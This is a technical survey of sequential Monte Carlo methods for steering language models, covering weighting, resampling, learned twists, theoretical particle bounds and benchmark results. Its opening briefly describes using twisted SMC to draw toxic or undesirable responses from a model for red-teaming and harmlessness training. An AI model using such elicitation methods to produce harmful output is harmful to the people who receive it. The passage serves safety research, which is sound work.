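Methods that correct samples toward a whole-response target have so far been used mostly to elicit harmful responses rather than prevent them. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) used sequential Monte Carlo to draw undesirable responses from a model, which helps find its weaknesses and train it to be harmless. They also derived bounds that estimate the KL divergence between a sampler and its target in both directions, which could also be used to measure the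 bias of a harmlessness method.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025), uses such samples for training. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward responses, weights them toward the target p(y) · exp(−b · r(y)), where b > 0 sets the strength, and lowers their probability in the main model.

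In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a response counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Under standard reinforcement learning, the probability of bad responses fell quickly and then nearly stopped falling. Under RePULSe, it kept falling and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

There are few enough two-token responses that the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a bad one with about 50,000 model evaluations. The same calculation would give the exact bias of a token-level rule in this setting, but their experiment compares only training methods.

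## Sequential Monte Carlo: how weighting and resampling correct the error

A token-level rule produces each response y with Z/W(y) times its probability under the sequence-level target, where W(y) is the product of the local normalisers at each token. The sampler already computes these normalisers to rescale the next-token probabilities, but then discards them. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps them and uses them to choose which of several partial responses to continue.

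### Weighting complete responses

The simplest version, importance sampling, works on complete responses. We draw N responses from a distribution q that we can sample from, give each one the weight

w(y) = p(y) · τ(y) / q(y)

and return one of the N with probability proportional to its weight. This doesn't require Z. It does require q to give positive probability to every response that the target can produce.

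For a token-level rule whose factors multiply to the tilt, q(y) = p(y) · τ(y) / W(y), so the weight w(y) is simply W(y).

In the two-token harmlessness example, the blocking rule starts with A 90% of the time. Responses starting with A have weight 0.2, and those starting with B have weight 0.9. With two particles, both start with A in 81% of runs, so the sampler returns a response starting with A. In another 18% of runs, one particle starts with A and the other with B, and the sampler returns the A response with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) = 0.182. The overall probability of returning a response that starts with A is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 · 0.182 = 0.843.

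| Particles | Chance that none starts with B | Chance of returning A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.782 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.721 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.672 | 0.006 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

Weighting only affects responses that the sampler has drawn, and with four particles about two thirds of runs contain no B. With N particles, the remaining error is roughly 0.58/N once N is more than a few.

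Weighting also reduces harm if the target makes harmful responses ten times less likely instead of excluding them. The weights are then 0.28 after A and 0.91 after B. The harm rate falls from 25.8% with one particle to 23.3% with four and 22.2% with ten, close to the target's 21.3%.

The average of w under q is Z, so the average of the N weights is an unbiased estimate of Z. The returned response is still biased for any finite N, because its probability depends on a weight divided by the sum of the weights, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Chan and colleagues prove both results, and also that the bias approaches zero as N grows.

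For long responses, N may have to be very large. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(π‖q). In the two-token example, this divergence is 0.20 nats. If a response contains 100 independent choices of the same kind, the divergence is 20 nats, and e^20 is about half a billion.

### Updating the weights token by token

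SMC avoids this by acting on the weights before the responses are complete, so it needs a weight for unfinished text. Let ψ(s) be a twist, an estimate of the future value of the prefix s, with ψ = 1 for the empty prefix and ψ(y) = τ(y) for a complete response. If the proposal q(a | s) adds token a to the prefix s, the particle's weight is multiplied by

[ p(a | s) / q(a | s) ] · [ ψ(s, a) / ψ(s) ]

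Over a complete response, all the twists cancel except the last one, τ(y), so the product is p(y) · τ(y) / q(y), the same weight as before. The earlier twists therefore affect only when a particle gains or loses weight.

Now suppose that the proposal is a token-level rule, q(a | s) = p(a | s) · u(s, a) / L(s), and that the twist changes by the same factor, so ψ(s, a)/ψ(s) = u(s, a). The update is then

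[ L(s) / u(s, a) ] · u(s, a) = L(s)

which is the local normaliser. It depends only on the prefix, so the sampler knows it before drawing the next token.

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) describe this weight as a form of "hindsight" in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. Masking let it write "mortg" and "infl", the beginnings of words it could not finish. After "mortg", the mask blocks the letters the model would most likely write next, so L is small and the particle loses most of its weight.

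The same update supplies the factor missing from the product of two models. In the invented example with physicists and authors, if we treat the rest of each answer as one token, the next normaliser is 0.001 after "a" and 0.81 after "Carl", which are exactly the missing factors.

### Resampling

Weights alone would leave most of the computation on particles that no longer matter. SMC therefore resamples from time to time, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones:

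1. Start with N empty responses, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token from the proposal and update its weight.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Give each of the new particles the average of the old weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all particles are complete, then return one with probability proportional to its weight.

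The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size,

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

which is N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For three particles starting with A and one starting with B, it is 1.5²/0.93, or 2.4 out of 4. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 0.9 · N. In this case, the next four particles would contain an average of 2.4 copies of the B particle and 1.6 copies of the A particles.

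If the sampler resamples after each choice in the response with 100 independent choices, each choice separately has the error in the table above. With 100 particles, each choice is A with probability 0.672 instead of 0.667, and the total variation distance for the whole response is about 0.05. The blocking rule alone gives a distance above 0.99, and importance sampling on complete responses would need hundreds of millions of samples.

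Running N particles doesn't have to take N times as long as running one, because they can run in parallel. Copies of a particle also share a prefix, so Lew and colleagues store the model's computations for each prefix and reuse them.

### What the effective sample size misses

The effective sample size is computed only from the weights of the existing particles, so it can be high even when the sampler has missed B entirely. If all four particles start with A, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 4, the maximum.

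The effective sample size also does not reflect the variety lost through resampling. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), which studies language models that fill in text in any order, points out that repeated resampling can leave particles descended from very few ancestors while the effective sample size stays high. Right after an ordinary resampling step, all weights are equal, so the effective sample size is high even if all the particles are copies of one.

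Resampling too often makes this worse. If 100 particles have equal weights and the sampler draws 100 new ones independently, it loses about 37 of the old ones on average, purely by chance. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) lists stratified, residual and systematic resampling as alternatives that add less randomness. With equal weights, all three keep every particle exactly once. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores variety after resampling by revising particles with Metropolis–Hastings steps.

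Inaccurate scores do more damage than random variation in sampling. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that reward models for reasoning steps are often overconfident early in a solution, when their scores carry little information. A few particles then receive nearly all the weight, and the sampler drops partial solutions that might have turned out to be correct.

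### Better proposals and better twists

For a given number of particles, the sampler is more accurate when the weights vary less. The two-token example shows how much the proposal matters. With many particles, the effective sample size is

- 27% of N if the base model writes the responses and the weight is 1 for harmless and 0 for harmful
- 62% of N if the blocking rule writes them and the weight is the local normaliser
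- 100% of N if the exact rule writes them, since every weight then equals Z

All three versions have the same target. The blocking rule is a better proposal than the base model because it uses no samples on responses that already break the constraint.

A better twist makes the correction earlier. In a long response, blocking may reveal a dangerous opening only when the permitted tokens run short, and by then most particles may have taken it. An accurate twist lowers the weight of those particles at the opening. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests that designers can write simple twists by hand, for example by rewarding partial sentences that contain words typical of a grammatical construction. It also requires that a twist be zero only if every completion has zero tilt, because otherwise the sampler would permanently discard responses that belong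 to the target.

### Learning the twist

Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove that the best twist is the future value V(s), up to a constant factor for each length. With this twist, the particles at every length follow the target's distribution over prefixes of that length. They also prove that, for any twist, the proposal that minimises the variance of the next weight update is p(a | s) · ψ(s, a), rescaled to sum to one. This is the token-level rule from earlier sections, with the learned twist as its value estimate.

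Their training method, contrastive twist learning, adjusts ψ to minimise

KL( π(s) ‖ π_ψ(s) ), summed over prefix lengths

where π_ψ(s) is proportional to p(s) · ψ(s). Each training step raises log ψ on prefixes of responses from the target and lowers it on prefixes from π_ψ, the distribution that the current twist defines. Once the two distributions match, the changes cancel on average. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises giving too little weight to prefixes that the target needs, which is the error that would make SMC discard them.

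The method trains the twist on samples from the target, which are what the twist is meant to help us draw. When rejection sampling is feasible, it supplies exact samples for training, and the trained twist makes later sampling much faster. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues run the sampler with the current twist and weight its complete responses by their true tilts. These samples are poor at first and improve as the twist improves.

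When the final tilt comes from a separate reward model that is too slow to run on every candidate token, the proposal uses an estimate for the last token, and the weight then corrects for the estimate's error. In their 2025 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues note that steering with the twist requires two network passes per token, one for the base model and one for the twist.

### Measuring the distance from the target

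SMC can also measure bias when Z is intractable. Let Ẑ be a run's estimate of Z. If the sampler resamples at every step, Ẑ is the product over steps of the average weight update. Ẑ is correct on average, and the average of a log is at most the log of the average, so the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z.

To get an upper bound on log Z, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the particles and run the same algorithm, except that it always keeps at least one copy of that sample at each resampling step. They prove that the average of log Ẑ is then at least log Z. The gap between the two bounds is at least KL(q‖π) + KL(π‖q), where q is now the distribution of the response that the sampler returns.

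In the two-token example, log Z is −1.309. With one particle, the bounds are −1.459 and −1.108, and their gap of 0.351 is exactly the sum of the two divergences. With four particles, the bounds tighten to −1.372 and −1.242, so the gap is 0.130, while the true sum of the divergences is 0.067.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on toxic stories, using a small model trained on children's stories. The target contained only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one. Importance sampling from the base model usually found none. SMC with the base model as proposal and a learned twist eventually gave tight bounds, but using the twist in the proposal as well took orders of magnitude fewer particles. Once the twist was in the proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt.

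They then measured the divergence of single responses from three targets: toxic stories, one-star product reviews, and 15-token passages that had to lead into a given 10-token continuation. The first four rows use the token-level rule with differently trained twists. The last two are models retrained toward the target, DPG by imitating samples from it and PPO by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives KL(q‖π), then KL(π‖q), in nats:

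| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Consistency between successive twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| Classifier for target and base prefixes (SIXO) | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| Classifier for the final attribute (FUDGE) | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
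| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

Because there is no resampling here, the first four rows measure the bias of token-level steering with a learned value estimate. The bias is moderate for the first two tasks and severe for the third. By the exponential rule for importance sampling, correcting the contrastive twist's bias would take only a handful of samples for the toxic stories (e^1.07 is about 3), but thousands for the passages (e^8.87 is about 7,000).

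Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be the better choice when exact target samples are available for training, as they were for the passages, and that contrastive twists may be better when such samples are unavailable. PPO came closest to the toxic target in KL(q‖π), the direction it optimises, but did worse in KL(π‖q), which is larger when a model rarely writes responses that are likely under the target.

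### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues proved in 2026 that SMC with the base model as proposal, resampling at every step, satisfies

total variation distance ≤ √( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

where

- H is the number of steps, which can be tokens or longer blocks
- C is the largest factor by which the exact rule raises any next-token probability above the base model's, so V(s, a) ≤ C · V(s)
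- D limits the error of the value estimate V̂ at every length
- N is the number of particles

More precisely, D is an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence between the target's prefixes and the distribution proportional to p(s) · V̂(s). At each length, that divergence equals

E_π[ V̂/V ] · E_π[ V/V̂ ] − 1

where E_π averages over the target's prefixes. It is zero for exact values. If V̂ is always within a factor of 1.1 of V, it is at most 0.009, and within a factor of 2 it is at most 0.56. Older analyses mostly required V̂ to be accurate at every prefix, while this one needs accuracy only on average. Under the same average condition, the guarantee for backtracking allowed individual responses to be far too rare.

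Take 100 steps, C = 2 and exact values, and ask for a distance of at most 0.1. The bound requires

N = 100² · 2 · 1 / 0.1² = 2,000,000

particles, or 200 million generated tokens for one response.

That many particles are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Golowich and colleagues give an example that meets these conditions and can be calculated exactly. The base model writes random bits, and a prefix has twice the future value if it ends in 1 instead of 0. The bits are independent under both the target and SMC, and each is 1 with probability 2/3 under the target and about 2/3 − 0.148/N under SMC with N particles. For 100 bits, about 13 particles reduce the distance to 0.1.

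The bound is so much larger because it must cover every problem with the same H, C and D, including ones where errors at different steps reinforce each other. Its proof also adds up the typical size of the error at each step as if none of the errors cancelled. In the paper's language-model experiments, D was far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but SMC still used the value estimates effectively.

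### Why perfect values are not enough for standard SMC

The random-bit example also gives a lower bound. The shift of 0.148/N affects every bit, so the average number of ones is off by an amount proportional to H/N, while the spread in the number of ones grows only as √H. The distance is therefore proportional to √H/N until it levels off. Golowich and colleagues conclude that standard SMC needs at least on the order of √H particles, even with perfect values.

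With perfect values, token-level steering needs only one particle to sample exactly from the target. Standard SMC does worse in this case because it draws tokens from the base model and uses the values only to choose among the resulting particles, so whether a particle continues depends on which others were drawn.

A modified version, SMC with rejection sampling, removes this dependence. It picks a random particle, extends it with a token from the base model, and keeps the result with probability V̂(s, a)/(η · V̂(s)), where η is large enough that this never exceeds one. It repeats this until it has N new particles. With N = 1, the method is token-level steering. Its error is at most the sum of √D_h over all steps, divided by √N, where D_h is the divergence at step h. Perfect values therefore give no error. For 100 steps, C = 2 and values within a factor of 1.1, about 9,000 particles guarantee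 a distance of at most 0.1, compared with about 2 million for standard SMC.

Because Ẑ is unbiased, we can also reduce the error by returning a run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starting again. Runs with too few valuable particles then count for less. In the two-token example, we can keep each run with probability Ẑ/0.9. A run with four A particles then has a 22% chance of being kept, and one with three A particles and a B has a 42% chance. The output starts with A exactly two thirds of the time, whatever the number of particles. In general, Ẑ has no such convenient maximum, so a small error remains. When V̂ is within a constant factor of V everywhere, this error falls exponentially with the number of particles, and N needs to grow only slightly faster than H.

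With imperfect values, the number of particles needed depends on response length for any method without lookahead, meaning one that selects its particles at each step without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently long responses, no such method can guarantee a distance of 1/3 or less with only log H/(4 · log log H) particles. This holds even if C = 2 and V̂ is always within a factor of about 20 of V. The limit matters little in practice, since the formula gives only 1.3 for a million steps, but it means that no fixed number of particles is enough at every length. It is not known where the number needed falls between this limit and the much larger upper bounds.

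### Guarantees from step-by-step consistency

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the quality of V̂ differently. They compare V̂(s) with its own average one step later and call the largest discrepancy the Bellman error, ε. An estimate with ε = 0 is consistent in the sense used earlier. They also assume that V̂ never rises or falls by more than a factor of L in one step. For T steps and a distance of at most δ, it is enough to have

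N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

With L = 2, 100 steps and δ = 0.1, the bound is 32,000 particles if ε = 0, 12 million if ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁹ if ε = 0.1. The figure for ε = 0 is well below the two million from Golowich and colleagues, partly because this bound grows with 1/δ instead of 1/δ². But the limit on how far V̂ may fall excludes hard constraints, where one forbidden token reduces the value to zero.

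If V̂ is within 10% of the true value everywhere, its Bellman error can still be as high as 21%, which is too large for Zhu and Lu's bound to be useful. Conversely, a Bellman error of 1% can compound over 100 steps until V̂ is off by a factor of 2.7. Zhu and Lu prove that with a Bellman error of ε, any sampler needs time at least proportional to (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case, which grows exponentially with T if ε is fixed. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, their SMC bound is polynomial.

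They treat token-level steering as SMC with a single particle and prove that its distance from the target is at most 2Tε. From this they infer that steering can get within δ of the target only if ε is below δ/(2T), but the upper bound shows only that this condition is sufficient, not that it is necessary. In the earlier three-letter example, the Bellman error is 5% and the distance after 100 letters is 0.19. The bound 2Tε is 10, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

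Zhu and Lu also correct the single-particle method without adding particles. They generate complete responses with approximate token-level steering and accept or reject each one with a Metropolis–Hastings step. When ε is proportional to 1/T, the number of these steps grows only with log(1/δ), so this method is preferable to SMC when the required accuracy is very high.

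## What sequential Monte Carlo has achieved in tests

Tests of SMC can measure whether the samples come closer to the target or whether the answers improve. Either can happen without the other, because the target may give poor answers high probability. Most tests use code, database queries and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, and few measure harmlessness.

Researchers usually measure answer quality by expected accuracy, the share of the final weight on correct particles. This equals the probability that a response drawn in proportion to its weight is correct. To measure closeness to the target π, they often average log Ẑ, where Ẑ is a run's estimate of the normalising constant Z. This average is at most log Z − KL(q‖π), so a higher value for a given prompt suggests less bias. Values can't be compared across prompts because Z differs.

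### Grammars and slower checks

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested each part of SMC separately on four tasks, with ten particles. A parser can quickly check every token in the vocabulary against a grammar, so the proposal masks ungrammatical tokens. Slower checks run only on the text already generated for a particle, and the results change that particle's weight.

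The tests covered four tasks, each with its own check on the partial output. For stating an agent's goal in a planning language, the check simulates the agent's plan and compares the result with the goal written so far. For writing Python for data science, it runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors. For turning questions into SQL queries, it confirms that each column belongs to one of the queried tables. For writing drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, it validates the partial formula.

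In the table, "weights" are the products of the local normalisers, and they correct the bias of masking. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where the score is a standard rating of drug-likeness. The Python task had no grammar mask, so several rows don't apply to it.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
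| Mask, weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask, check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, check, weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Mask, check, weights, resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The rows for "Mask" alone, "Mask" with weights, and "Mask" with weights and resampling use no information beyond the grammar, so comparing them shows the effect of correcting token-level bias alone. Adding weights raised the SQL and molecule scores by about four points each, and resampling gave no further gain. On the goals task, weighting ten complete drafts had no effect, but resampling the drafts during generation raised accuracy from 8% to 40%.

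Loula and colleagues call the gains from weighting modest, and suggest that masking is less biased on these tasks than in ordinary prose. That seems right for SQL and molecules, but on goal inference the bias was apparently large, and ten complete drafts were too few to correct it.

Adding the check improved results on every task, most of all on the goal and molecule tasks. Some of this gain comes from extra information rather than better sampling. For example, the Python check runs the program on a test case supplied with the task, and the supplied test cases also determine the score.

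To measure how close the samples came to the target, Loula and colleagues ran each method that used the check 100 times on one representative prompt per task. Adding weights brought the samples significantly closer on every task, but of the three tasks with a mask, it improved accuracy only on SQL. Resampling brought the samples closer on goals and Python. It made no significant difference to closeness on molecules, even though it raised their score from 0.404 to 0.577. With only one prompt per task, this measurement can't show how much of the improvement in answers came from better sampling.

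### Proposals that look ahead

Masking is biased, and it can also leave a response unfinished. It permits any token that can still lead to a valid ending, however distant, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* measured this on JSON function calls written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a limit of 128 tokens. Even with 16 particles, 4.6% of the outputs under ordinary masking were invalid.

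The paper proposes two replacements for the mask. The first represents the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads tokens and accepts the text if it ends in certain states. The algorithm works backwards from the length limit to find which states can still reach an accepting state in the remaining tokens. It blocks every token that leads to any other state, so all outputs are valid. Generation took 1.10 times as long as without steering, compared with 1.08 times for an ordinary mask.

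This length-aware mask still treats likely and nearly impossible valid endings alike. The second proposal estimates how likely the valid endings are, using a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the base model. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and draws each token from probabilities that depend only on its current state. Because that state summarises the past, dynamic programming can compute the total probability of all valid continuations of the right length for every pair of hidden state and automaton state, which is impossible for the base model itself.

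The proposal combines this with the base model:

q(a | s) ∝ p(a | s)^w · p_h(a | s, valid)^(1−w)

Here p_h is the hidden Markov model and w is a tuned weight between the two. If the hidden Markov model imitates the base model poorly, the proposal becomes less efficient, but the target stays the same because the particle weights correct for the difference. Using the same estimate as a twist further improved results on a task where GPT-2 Large had to write sentences containing given keywords.

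On the JSON function calls, four particles with the larger hidden Markov model reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for 16 particles with ordinary masking. But the larger model slowed generation by a factor of 10.2, so if time grows in proportion to the number of particles, its four particles take more than twice as long as the 16 masked ones. With 16 particles, a smaller hidden Markov model was nearly as accurate as the larger one (71.5% against 71.6%) and slowed generation by a factor of 3.1.

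On SQL queries, where the smaller version supplied the estimates, the accuracies were:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Length-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, the weight has no effect and the output follows the proposal. The hidden Markov model did worst there, presumably because it is a crude imitation of Llama, but it overtook the others with more particles, when the weights could correct its mistakes. With eight particles, the length-aware mask was nearly as accurate as the hidden Markov model and took much less computation. The test used 500 queries, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the differences between proposals are uncertain.

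### Combining prompts and models

Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the same model, or two different models, using ten particles and 100 examples per task. They tried targets proportional to the smaller or the larger of the two probabilities of each whole response, as well as the product and the average.

The results below are for SMC and the corresponding token-level rules, tested with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on sorting words alphabetically. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

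| Combination | Token-level rule | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 26.6% ± 3.6 | 29.0% ± 1.3 |
| Product | 26.2% ± 1.6 | 28.5% ± 1.1 |
| Average | 26.0% ± 0.9 | 27.3% ± 1.0 |
| Maximum | 26.0% ± 1.8 | 26.1% ± 1.0 |

The better of the two prompts scored 26.2% alone. Multiplying the prompts' probabilities token by token did not improve on that score, while SMC added about two points. This gain is small compared with the mismatch in the GPT-2 experiment with physicists and authors. The token-level product may have done less damage here because a sorted list leaves little room for generic openings that have no good continuation.

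Combining prompts through SMC had larger effects with other models. The minimum raised Llama-3.1-8B from 37.1% with its better prompt to 43.2% on word sorting, and from 36.9% to 42.4% on SQL. But Qwen2.5-7B fell from 84.8% to 79.1% on GSM8K, where its other prompt scored only 66.8%. Chan and colleagues suggest that a combination helps most when both prompts partly succeed on the same examples, because the correct answer is then the one they agree on.

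They also compared estimated closeness with accuracy while varying the number of particles. For products and minima, accuracy was mostly higher when samples were closer. For averages and maxima, the relationship was weak and usually slightly negative.

When the target was an average, more accurate sampling could not beat the better prompt, because the exact average of two response distributions has an accuracy halfway between theirs. On word sorting, Qwen's two prompts scored 13.6% and 4.5%, and SMC scored 9.6%, close to the 9.05% expected from exact sampling.

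### Rewards for code and mathematics

*Sampling for Quality* adds rewards for partial solutions, with 16 particles that grow in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science. After resampling, it looks for duplicated particles with low rewards and tries to replace their latest block. It judges each replacement partly by two sampled continuations. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

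| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC for the power distribution | 71.6% | 68.3% | 31.3% |
| SMC with rewards | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| The same, with revision | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

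The HumanEval comparison with Best-of-N is not a fair test of sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo uses a reward that comes from running unit tests, and unit tests also determine whether the final program is correct, while Best-of-N ranks complete programs by their probability under the base model. A fairer baseline would draw several programs and return one that passes the available tests.

The last two SMC rows use the same reward, so comparing them gives better evidence that revision helps. On 82 HumanEval problems, plain SMC with rewards stopped improving at 73%, however many particles it had. With revision, accuracy kept rising to 94%, at about 144,000 tokens per problem. The full method, which includes revision, didn't always score highest. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 42.4% with the full method and 43.0% with a low temperature.

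These results also provide little evidence of closeness to a target distribution, because the method has no single target. The SMC steps target a reward-weighted version of low-temperature sampling, while the revisions, applied only to low-reward duplicates, target a reward-weighted power distribution. The method is better understood as a search for high-reward responses.

Golowich and colleagues directly tested how closely SMC's output matches the target, in a setting where they could sample from the target and compute exact future values. The target was the distribution of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, under one prompt, and the base was the same model's distribution under another. The future value of a prefix is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. They distorted this value by different amounts and ran SMC with 32 particles on 64-token stories.

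The more the estimated values distorted the distribution over prefixes, the further SMC's samples were from the target. With exact values, the error grew with the divergence between the two prompts' distributions. Adding particles reduced the error. All three results agree with the theory, although the error had to be measured indirectly, by comparing the average log-probabilities that the two prompts gave to the samples.

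In mathematics, closeness was no longer linked to accuracy. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored partial solutions. Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times on every Math500 problem, choosing the highest-scoring particle at the end. SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as Best-of-32 on the great majority of problems, so its advantage didn't come from a few unusual ones.

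They then made the reward model's scores more or less extreme and compared the error in the resulting value estimates with SMC's accuracy on ten problems, this time picking the final particle at random. A larger error often went with higher accuracy. They attribute this to extreme scores eliminating wrong partial solutions more effectively, though such scores also eliminate some right ones.

Losing correct solutions is a serious sampling error, but it may not affect accuracy at all, so distance from the target is the wrong measure for someone who wants a single correct answer. Suppose the target π puts half its probability on each of two correct solutions to a problem. A sampler q that always writes the first is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from π, and KL(π‖q) is infinite, but every answer it gives is correct.

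### Corrections that change only the wording

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) found in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that changing the target mattered far more than using a more accurate sampler. They object that under the power distribution p(y)^α/Z, different lines of reasoning compete for probability even when they reach the same answer. Suppose ten lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.06, lead to the right answer, and one with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer has a probability of 60% under the base model but only 18% under the power distribution at α = 2.

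Their alternative first adds up the probability of all the reasoning that leads to an answer, and only then sharpens:

π(answer) = m(answer)^K / Z

Here m is the total probability of the answer over all lines of reasoning. At K = 2, the right answer in the example gets 69%. The method approximates this target by generating K lines of reasoning independently, then generating one answer. At every token of the answer, it multiplies the K next-token distributions and rescales the result. This is the same token-level product rule as before, and it omits the same factor for the overlap between continuations.

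On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, the new target raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 29.6% to about 34%. Arzhantsev and colleagues then corrected the token-level rule with sequential Monte Carlo, using four lines of reasoning and eight particles. The weights were uneven enough to trigger an average of 2.7 resampling steps per problem.

The correction hardly changed the programs. On the 62 problems where the corrected and uncorrected versions both produced Python code, 41 pairs of programs were identical and 15 differed only in variable names or imports. The researchers read the other six pairs and judged that they implemented the same logic. All eight particles follow the same four lines of reasoning, which probably already determine the algorithm, so the weights can affect only the wording. A correction applied during the reasoning might have mattered more, but the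 researchers didn't test one.

### Power sampling and the value of its target

Power-SMC, the SMC sampler for the power distribution in the table of rewards, beat low-temperature sampling on all three benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the sampler doesn't get close to the power distribution, so its results may not be evidence that getting closer improves reasoning.

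With 64 particles and α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. Resampling restored the number of particles but not their variety, and by the end the particles shared only six distinct prefixes. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed the samples, although it should push them toward more probable responses.

Talwar and colleagues found related problems in two other samplers. At high α, the revision method of Karan and Du rarely accepts a new version unless it is more probable than the old one, so it moves toward more probable text instead of sampling. In the method of Ji and colleagues, the single most probable completion dominates the averages.

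They then replaced Power-SMC's weighted resampling with a simple rule that, at regular intervals, keeps the most probable partial responses and copies them. This recreated most of the gain over low-temperature sampling. The gain can therefore be real, but it seems to come from searching for responses with high probability under the base model rather than from matching the power distribution.

Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution to see what an accurate sampler would achieve. They started from low-temperature sampling, so the models had to learn only the factor that depends on later tokens. The trained models came much closer to the power distribution than Power-SMC did, but they improved on low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task, and the gains were noisy. However, a modest amount of training raised the chance that at least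 one of several sampled answers was correct.

Power sampling can also make answers worse. In tests by Arzhantsev and colleagues, Karan and Du's sampler lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 80.6% to 76.2%. But with Qwen3-4B, it raised accuracy on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, from 84.3% to 89.0%. Since the sampler can be far from its target, these figures don't show what exact power sampling would do.

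### Why the results disagree

Sequence length explains some of the disagreement about resampling. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal with variance v, the effective sample size is about N · e^(−v). A fall in effective sample size from 64 to 8 over 64 tokens then means that v is log 8, or 2.1. Talwar and colleagues argue that this variance grows in proportion to length. If so, an effective sample size of one after 640 tokens without resampling would require 8^10 particles, or about a billion.

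By contrast, resampling hardly mattered in the tests by Chan and colleagues. For the minimum of two prompts, they varied the threshold that triggers resampling, including a setting that never resampled, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points for any pair of task and model. They conclude that the gain over token-level rules came mainly from the weights. The outputs in this comparison were word lists, SQL queries and JSON objects, which are much shorter than worked solutions. Loula and colleagues likewise found no benefit from resampling on SQL.

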